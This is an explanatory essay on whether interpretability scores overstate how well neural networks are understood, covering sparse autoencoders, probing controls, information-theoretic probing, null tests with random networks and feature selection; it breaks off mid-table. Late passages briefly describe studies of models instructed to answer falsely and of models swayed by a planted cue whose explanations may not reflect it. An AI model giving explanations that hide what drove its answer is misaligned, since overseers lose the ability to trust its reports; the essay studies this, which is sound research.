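# Do interpretability metrics that reward predictive features overstate how understandable models are?

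## What is being measured, and what overstating would mean

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by studying what happens inside it. A large language model, the kind of network behind AI chatbots, reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a probability for each token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic that were set by training rather than written by hand. Researchers can inspect every number in the computation, but what most of them mean is unclear.

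Researchers measure progress in interpretability by scoring their explanations. They propose that an internal component of a network represents a certain thing, and most scores measure how well one predicts the other. Whether these scores overstate how well networks are understood depends on what the component has to predict and which components are scored.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

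Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. At a given layer and token, they form a list, or vector, *h*, with hundreds or thousands of entries. A feature is a property of the input, or of the ongoing computation, that the network represents in its activations. It is often represented as a direction, and the further *h* extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A feature could be a familiar property, such as the text being in French, or one that no language has a word for.

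Usage varies on whether a feature must be understandable to humans. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that may lack any natural human description, but then uses "feature" for the representation of a human-interpretable concept. Under that narrow definition every feature is understandable, so asking what share of features people can understand only makes sense under a wider one. According to the same survey, most interpretability research looks at concepts humans readily understand and leaves the others underexplored.

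Reading features off single neurons often fails, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

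Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features, each either on (1) or off (0), that share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. This number is 1 when only the first feature is on and −1 when only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because *h* is then 0, just as when both are off. If each feature is on independently for a fraction *p* of inputs, both are on for *p*² of them, or one input in 400 at *p* = 0.05. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, about 95% in this case, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A poor result from a simple tool is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

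Probes are the simplest tool for reading activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property they must choose in advance. They collect labeled sentences, record the activations for each one, train the classifier on them, and test it on new sentences. Because the classifier can learn some of the task by itself, careful studies also report selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels.

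A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. An encoder turns *h* into a long list *z*, mostly zeros; a decoder *D* multiplies each nonzero entry by its direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *z* = encoder(*h*).

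The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for sparsity. Researchers typically fix every direction at length one. Otherwise, training could shrink *z* and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making *z* sparser. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is only a candidate feature until further evidence confirms it.

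This objective doesn't refer to human words or to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues see leaving out the output as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check. Legibility, meaning that a person or a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description, comes in through the choice of λ and the scoring after training. On the choice of λ, *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about disputes in the field, warns that the more sparsity researchers insist on, the more interpretable the latents will seem and the less trustworthy the SAE is likely to be.

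### What a feature can be rewarded for predicting

One latent in the Anthropic model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Researchers can test such a latent against a property that humans have labelled. Bricken and colleagues built a numerical indicator of Arabic script and found a correlation of 0.74 with the latent's activity over 40 million tokens. Researchers can also compute a description score, which measures how well a written description, such as "text in Arabic script", predicts where the latent will be active. Or they can test the latent against the model's output. When the team removed the latent's contribution (ablation), the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

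This latent does well on both the label and the output, and the description fits it, but many latents don't do as well. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 language models and gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 vocabulary tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear among those 20 tokens. The output score measures how far amplifying the latent raises one of them in the model's predictions. A layer 8 latent that fires on the word "primary" scored 0.82 on input and 0.000005 on output, while a layer 22 latent associated with "hair" scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output. Latents rarely scored high on both, and those in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

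Metrics based on labels or descriptions favour legible features. People can only label properties they have a concept of, so label-based metrics leave out features without a name. Description scores measure legibility directly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced an early method for writing and scoring descriptions automatically, notes that a short text cannot capture very complex behaviour and that some neurons may represent concepts humans have no words for.

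There may be many such concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two sets that only partly overlap. Its example is chess, where early studies of engines found correlates of familiar ideas such as king safety, while later work extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters. An illegible feature may become legible with effort, but a score built on the existing vocabulary would have counted king safety and missed the new concepts.

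The model's output is a more neutral target. A latent can change the next-token probabilities whether or not anyone can describe it, so a score that counts every change gives an unreadable latent full credit. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used this target in training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, because they were concerned that ordinary SAEs may learn the structure of the dataset more than that of the network. Their SAEs minimise the difference between the model's original output probabilities and its output probabilities when it runs on the reconstructed activations. The resulting dictionaries explained more of the network's performance with fewer latents, without being less interpretable, so rewarding effects on the output need not favour unreadable features.

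A test is no longer neutral once it requires an effect that people can put into words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) defines an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the output. Its example is a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although there is no simple description of the inputs that activate it. A test based on input descriptions would miss that latent. A latent with a large effect that people can't describe would fail both tests.

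### How a score can overstate understanding

Information can be present in a network and go unused. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studies models that reason in their activations, notes that a direction "can be readable without being causal". Most scoring of SAE latents cannot detect this difference because it checks descriptions against activity alone. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this approach "entirely correlational". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions with interventions as well as against activity, and found that even the most confident ones had little or no causal efficacy.

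Sometimes the network does use the feature, but not in the way suggested by the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and pushes the output towards the concept of war. Both facts are needed to see that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "the activations encode this property" to "this account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of that scale, so treating it as evidence for a claim near the top is a form of overstatement.

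Choosing which features to present can also make a model seem more understandable than it is. Bricken and colleagues say the features they examine in detail are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and they assess the rest separately. Readers of a demonstration may not distinguish the two groups, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in prominent demonstrations may not represent the wider distribution. Selection can also raise an average score. The method in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) produced more high-scoring features than its rivals, but also more low-scoring ones. It reached the highest average score after the researchers excluded some of the low-scoring features, a step they disclose but one that would raise any method's average.

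Finally, the scores may cover only a small share of the model. Scores for latents leave out whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without capturing the right features. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features while reaching 71% explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Any statement about coverage therefore has to specify what is being covered, such as variance or features.

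### An example with invented numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose a network has 1,000 features, all equally important to its output, and 200 of them are legible. A team wants to know how the network recognises toxic comments, so it keeps the 50 features whose activity best predicts human labels of toxicity. Of these, 45 are legible. The team correctly reports that 90% of the features it examined are legible, but only 20% of all the network's features are. The 45 legible features the team found make up 4.5% of the network's total.

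The filter passed 45 of the 200 legible features (22.5%) and 5 of the 800 others (about 0.6%), so a legible feature was 36 times as likely to pass. Labels that match human concepts are enough to produce this bias, even if nobody intended it. The small sample doesn't explain the result, because 50 features drawn at random would include only about ten legible ones, give or take three.

A pilot study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) supports this. Its 80 neurons from the vision model DINOv2 had an average interpretability score of 0.556. Simulated random draws of ten neurons averaged 0.559, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and draws of thirty halved that spread. Adding features reduces the noise in a random sample, but adding features chosen by the same filter does not remove the bias in a filtered one.

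Features may not all matter equally, so we can weight each one by how much the model's error rises when researchers ablate it alone. If each illegible feature weighs twice as much as a legible one, the 200 legible features carry 200 of 1,800 units of weight. If each legible feature weighs eight times as much as an illegible one, they carry 1,600 of 2,400.

| What the figure counts (invented numbers) | Legible share |
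|---|---|
| The 50 features that passed the filter | 90% |
| All 1,000 features, equal weights | 20% |
| All features by effect on output, illegible ones weighing twice as much | 11% |
| All features by effect on output, legible ones weighing eight times as much | 67% |

The team's 90% is the same in every case. The weighted figure can fall below the plain count or rise far above it, so a count of all features may *understate* how much of the behaviour people can follow. Weighting is also difficult because it assumes that the effects of separate features add up. If two features can substitute for each other, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Bricken and colleagues suggest measuring importance by each feature's independent contribution to the model's error, but see "significant conceptual issues" with this.

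### The worry and the reply

Critics within AI safety research worry about how such scores direct the field, as well as about individual scores being inflated. They argue that because nobody knows independently what a network is doing, researchers tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks right to them, and explanations look right when the mechanism is simple enough for a person to grasp. Methods that produce such explanations attract attention and further work, so this kind of evaluation favours methods that explain simple mechanisms well and does nothing to select methods for the difficult mechanisms that matter most to safety. Cherry-picking makes this worse because it rewards a method's best case, while a safety tool has to work in the average or worst case. Using a numerical metric doesn't solve the problem if the metric measures the same preference for explanations that look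 right.

Other researchers have made parts of the same argument. Hewitt and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which a researcher who names a unit the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that researchers generally give less priority to checking how faithfully an SAE reproduces the network than to how interpretable its features look, and that no one has established that SAEs reliably find a model's most prevalent concepts.

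The opposing view is that a metric can be partial without misleading anyone who knows what it counts. A figure reported as "90% of the features that passed this filter" is true of those features, and perhaps useful. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an interpretation can inform people without revealing how the model works, giving the example of a diagnostic model that supports its diagnosis by pointing to similar cases.

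## Probes and the controls on their accuracy

When a classifier can predict a property from a layer's activations, researchers often conclude that the layer represents that property. Between 2019 and 2021, people studying language models identified several ways this conclusion can be wrong and proposed controls for most of them. Their arguments apply to any score that rewards prediction.

### What a probe's accuracy depends on

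A probe predicts labels, such as each word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective), from one layer of a frozen network trained for another purpose, for example judging whether a review is favourable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe's accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the labelled sentences. An accuracy of 87.8%, Belinkov's example, means little without a comparison. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, of a probe on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context), or of a probe on the same network with random weights. Some also estimate a ceiling, such as human performance.

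High accuracy can come from the input. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can score well even if the network only passes along the identity of each word. High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity. With enough parameters and training data, a probe can learn to identify each word and memorise its tag, in which case the network has contributed only the word's identity.

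### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of this memorising a probe can do in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every distinct word (a word type) a random tag, drawn from the same 45 part-of-speech tags as the real task and in roughly the same proportions. If "run" drew tag 10, the correct answer was 10 every time "run" occurred, whether as a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to learn each word's tag individually. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

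They also built a control for a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent (a verb, for example, is the parent of its subject). For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which made its parent always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

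The activations came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per tag, and a bilinear probe is its counterpart for pairs of words. The other probes are multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that here have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

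| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

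Even the linear part-of-speech probe gets 71.2% of random tags right, compared with 97.2% of real tags, so its selectivity is 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer raises accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points, to 97.3%, and accuracy on random tags by 21.6 points, to 92.8%, so selectivity drops to 4.5 points. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer is slightly more accurate on the random rules than on English grammar.

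Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers on the real task, not that it did, so the probe's accuracy is ambiguous. Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe is sometimes the better choice, because the bilinear probe couldn't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. To raise selectivity, they made the probe smaller. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer part-of-speech probe still scored 97.2% on real tags but only 80.6% on random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, had little effect on selectivity.

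Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained network that took ELMo's word embeddings as input. The probe was barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but its selectivity was highest there, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammatical information that ELMo derived from context.

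By that explanation, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, and Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) made this an objection in *Probing via Prompting*. If learning random labels depended only on the probe, control accuracy should be the same whichever network supplied the activations. They ran the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. A multilayer probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the random copy, and a linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%.

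The control task and the random network can lead to opposite conclusions about which method is most prone to learning the task by itself. Li and colleagues proposed prompting as an alternative to probes, using a short trained prefix to get the language model to do the labelling itself. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear one, which suggests it is the most prone to learning the task. On the random GPT-2, it tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, close to the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%. This suggests prompting is the least prone. A careful study therefore needs both controls. Belinkov adds that assigning random labels to words suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build such a control for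 properties of whole sentences.

### Effort and information

Accuracy on a fixed dataset also doesn't show how much effort the probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort directly by treating probing as data compression. A sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender uses a probe to predict the labels and transmits them in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label with probability one half takes one bit and a near-certain label takes almost none.

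The receiver needs the probe too, and there are two ways to charge for it. One is to count the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending any weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits per part-of-speech tag. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, use them to code the next batch, retrain on everything so far, and continue until the dataset is complete. The total length is

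*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in batch *i* + 1 | their activations),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first batch, *K* the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ the probe trained on the first *i* batches. If the activations are organised around the property, a few examples reveal the pattern and later batches are cheap. Random labels have no pattern, so the probe must keep paying for each new word.

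Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a two-layer probe. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The online code, however, took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. At the first contextual layer, it took 96 and 515 kilobits. They also tried ten probes of different sizes and depths at the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

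Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's weights above the embeddings, first-layer tagging accuracy on a larger corpus dropped only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. But for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the version of code length that counts the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for the trained network's, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, although the online code was shorter for the trained network.

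Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a good probe should be weak. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that an activation vector *R* reveals about a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before *R* is known, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so every probe underestimates the information *R* carries about the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to weaken the probe deliberately, or to ask whether it extracted the structure from *R* or learned the task itself.

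The argument then undermines probing itself. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one can recover the whole sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does, since processing the sentence can't add any. A perfect probe would recover whatever the sentence determines. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it would teach us about language and nothing about the network. The same reasoning applies to a random network, as long as it produces different activations for different sentences.

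Pimentel and colleagues also dispute the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although they argue that remembering words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals, and took this as a sign that unselective probes can misrepresent the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so a weaker probe would mislead more often.

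Instead of using random labels, they compare the activations with a version that keeps only the identity of the word, without its context. The difference in information shows how much the context contributes. They tested a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages against fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in five languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels, its estimate was higher in all eleven, by at most 12.2%. Much of what a probe finds in BERT about parts of speech is therefore available from the words alone.

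Several of the differences were negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to probes trained on limited data, and they acknowledge that such probes partly measure how easily the information can be extracted. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Code length is one candidate, since it measures the effort of extraction as well as the result. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) compared random labels with the context-stripping control and, as Belinkov reports, found the two criteria almost equivalent, so the dispute over controls may matter less in practice than in principle.

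### Decodable but not used

None of these measures tests whether the network does anything with the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset they kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, nearly 70,000 for training, so tense couldn't help to tell the answers apart. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for the property.

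Restricting the training data barely changed the probes' accuracy. In one recurrent network, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. For subject number, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. Memorised words can't explain these results, because the words that reveal the property in the probe's training set did not occur in its test set. The rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense training data, but that seems too few to explain why accuracy barely changed.

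Most of the information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained in a separate run. With random starting embeddings and the full training data, probe accuracy on tense in the same kind of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In synthetic tests, Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could recover a property from networks with accuracy well above chance even when the property was noise with respect to the network's task.

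In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from a network's activations and tested what the network could no longer do. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer, which predicts words. Because any deletion may do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With its activations intact, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. This figure is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

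| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

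The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and phrase boundaries, both of which probes found with good accuracy. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions, while deleting phrase boundaries did not lower it at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word prediction accuracy (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the probe accuracies are hard to compare because dependency labels have 41 possible values and phrase boundaries have two.

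Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that BERT uses, but their evidence for this is less convincing. Deleting the labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves very little. This lowered accuracy by 87 points, but deleting as many random directions lowered it by 82. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as happens in its training, both deletions left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own rule is no evidence of use. Phrase boundaries did matter slightly in this setting, since deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Whether BERT "uses" a property thus depends on the task and the layer, and the method only removes what a linear probe can find.

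There is also evidence that the effort needed to decode a property can indicate how much a model uses it. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that a model's predictions tended to agree more with a property when the code for that property was shorter.

### What has followed

These experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the controls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies the random-label control to Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. It counts a task as decodable only if the right answer is among the probe's top ten guesses at least 10% of the time and the probe beats its control by at least five points. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on probe size, and it explicitly treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability alone.

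Some recent work reverses the direction of probing and measures how much of the activations a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs a speech model's activations from known properties of the recording. In a model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance there. That share may still matter to the output, but explaining so little of the variance is a poor basis for saying that people understand what the layer represents.

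Comparison with random networks has become a formal test. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods identified brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for the same kind of false positive in probing. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than chance, and several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated significantly with sentiment, even though this BERT was untrained. They list similar failures for other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

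Their proposed test uses random networks as null models. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared probe accuracy on trained models with accuracy on 20 random copies. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers were starting to score higher. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. For the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, the final layers clearly beat copies that kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything above them. The test is strict because, with 20 copies, the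 lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer must therefore beat every copy to pass the usual 5% threshold, and failing is weak evidence that it has learned nothing. Passing also proves little. Méloux and colleagues call removing artefacts that also appear in random networks "a very low bar", and beating a random network shows only that training added decodable information, not that the network uses it.

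Subtracting a control adds error, because the control is itself an estimate. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen test questions during training, and subtracted a baseline to remove the effect of superficial differences between the sets of questions. One result looked significant at *p* = 0.0075. When Braun re-estimated the baseline on other random splits and included its variation, *p* rose to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, so a small value needs the same caution.

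The difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also affects which layers researchers study, because they commonly train a probe at every layer and choose the layer where it is most accurate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, studies models instructed to answer falsely. It starts from probes whose accuracy peaks around layer 14 of one Llama model and layer 21 of a Gemma model, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate what such probes decode from what drives behaviour.

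Sometimes probe accuracy cannot identify the layer where intervening on a model has the largest effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to distinguish two kinds of reasoning task inside Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe on the full activations succeeded at every layer, apparently because words such as "True" and "and" revealed the task. A probe limited to a single direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15 but did not single out layer 5, where intervening had the largest effect.

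Decodability may also peak sharply at the wrong layer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. The models then had to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation drew on the cue. He chose the layer where the cue was most decodable (layer 3 in one model and layer 2 in another), and a linear reconstruction there captured about 95% of the variation the cue caused. But erasing the decoded direction barely changed the explanation's first word.

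Eftekharizadeh argues that this way of choosing a layer favours layers that still hold a nearly literal copy of the input, usually early ones, and cannot distinguish a layer that encodes the cue from one that the explanation draws on. A comparison between two Llama models supports the distinction between encoding a cue and using it. The cue changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often as the larger model's (29.7% against 63.8%), but it was almost equally decodable in both. The failed interventions do not settle whether the explanations use the cue, since the explanations could draw on it at another layer or in a form that a single direction does not capture.

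## Choosing dictionary features because they predict a label

Researchers often choose latents the way they choose layers, by looking for the ones that best predict a label. A dictionary can hold a million unnamed latents, so anyone studying how a model represents basketball needs a way to find the relevant ones, and labelled texts provide it. The usual procedure, k-sparse probing, also serves as a benchmark. Researchers count it in a dictionary's favour if a few latents predict many familiar labels well.

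### From a ranking to a name

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use a typical version. As for an ordinary probe, they collect texts that have a property (label 1) or lack it (label 0), but they pass the activations at each text's last token through an SAE's encoder. For each latent *i* they compute

*d*ᵢ = | average of *z*ᵢ over texts with label 1 − average of *z*ᵢ over texts with label 0 |.

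They keep the *k* latents with the largest *d* and train a linear classifier on only those. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Other versions report accuracy instead.

One task is to tell from an athlete's name whether they play basketball. The best single latent reached an AUC of 0.943, and a language model that read the latent's triggers described it as responding to basketball teams, players and related terms. The score shows only that the latent separates basketball players' names from other athletes' names well. It isn't enough to call the latent the studied model's basketball feature, because it doesn't show how the latent behaves on other texts or whether the model uses it.

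### What chance alone produces

The winner of a large search can look good by luck. Suppose that none of a dictionary's *m* latents has anything to do with the label, and that a researcher has *n* labelled texts. The measured correlation between one irrelevant latent and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. If it is roughly normally distributed, the probability that it lies further than *t* from zero is at most exp(−*nt*²/2). Among *m* latents, the expected number beyond *t* is therefore at most *m* exp(−*nt*²/2). Setting this to one gives the approximate size of the largest chance correlation:

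*t* ≈ √(2 ln *m* / *n*).

| Latents in the dictionary | 200 texts | 1,024 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 131,000 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The highest correlation expected by chance depends heavily on the number of texts but only slightly on the size of the dictionary, which enters the formula through a logarithm. With 200 texts, a correlation of 0.3 would be over four standard deviations from zero for a latent chosen in advance, but it is unremarkable for the best of 16,000 latents. The formula slightly overestimates this correlation for real dictionaries, because many latents overlap and many fire too rarely to correlate strongly with the label. A latent that fires on one text in 200 can't have a correlation above 0.07 with an evenly split label.

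Combining latents makes chance correlations stronger. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) explains that even four irrelevant variables, chosen from many, can together correlate very highly with a target. If a researcher used 200 texts to choose the 16 latents most correlated with a label from 16,000 independent, irrelevant ones, and then fitted a linear combination of them to the same texts, its correlation with the label would be about 0.7. With 10,000 texts, it would be about 0.14.

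*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) describes a gene study in which a model with 25 selected measurements had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. That correlation should be compared with the distribution of correlations that the best 25 measurements would reach if none of them were related to the outcome, rather than with zero. By the paper's standard, a fit is impressive only if it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution. For latents, a researcher can estimate the distribution by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the whole search after each shuffle.

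### What held-out data leaves in place

A simpler remedy is to choose the latents on one set of texts and score them on another. An irrelevant latent that was chosen by luck then scores at chance. Kantamneni and colleagues do this, with an average of 1,945 test texts per task, so luck can't explain an AUC of 0.94. They also choose between methods on separate validation data, because trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever does best on the test set would let luck affect the selection again.

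Held-out texts don't help when the label is correlated with another property, because the correlation usually holds in those texts too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the available data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that one neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine *el*. The neuron could respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could respond to men, in which case there may be no bias. Only sentences that separate the two properties, such as ones about female doctors, can show which it responds to.

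The same problem occurs less cleanly in real datasets. For each of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 latents with the largest *d* from a dictionary of 131,000, found the one that classified best on its own, and had GPT-4o describe it. They then sorted some of these best latents by hand.

| Task | Test AUC | What the description mentions | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
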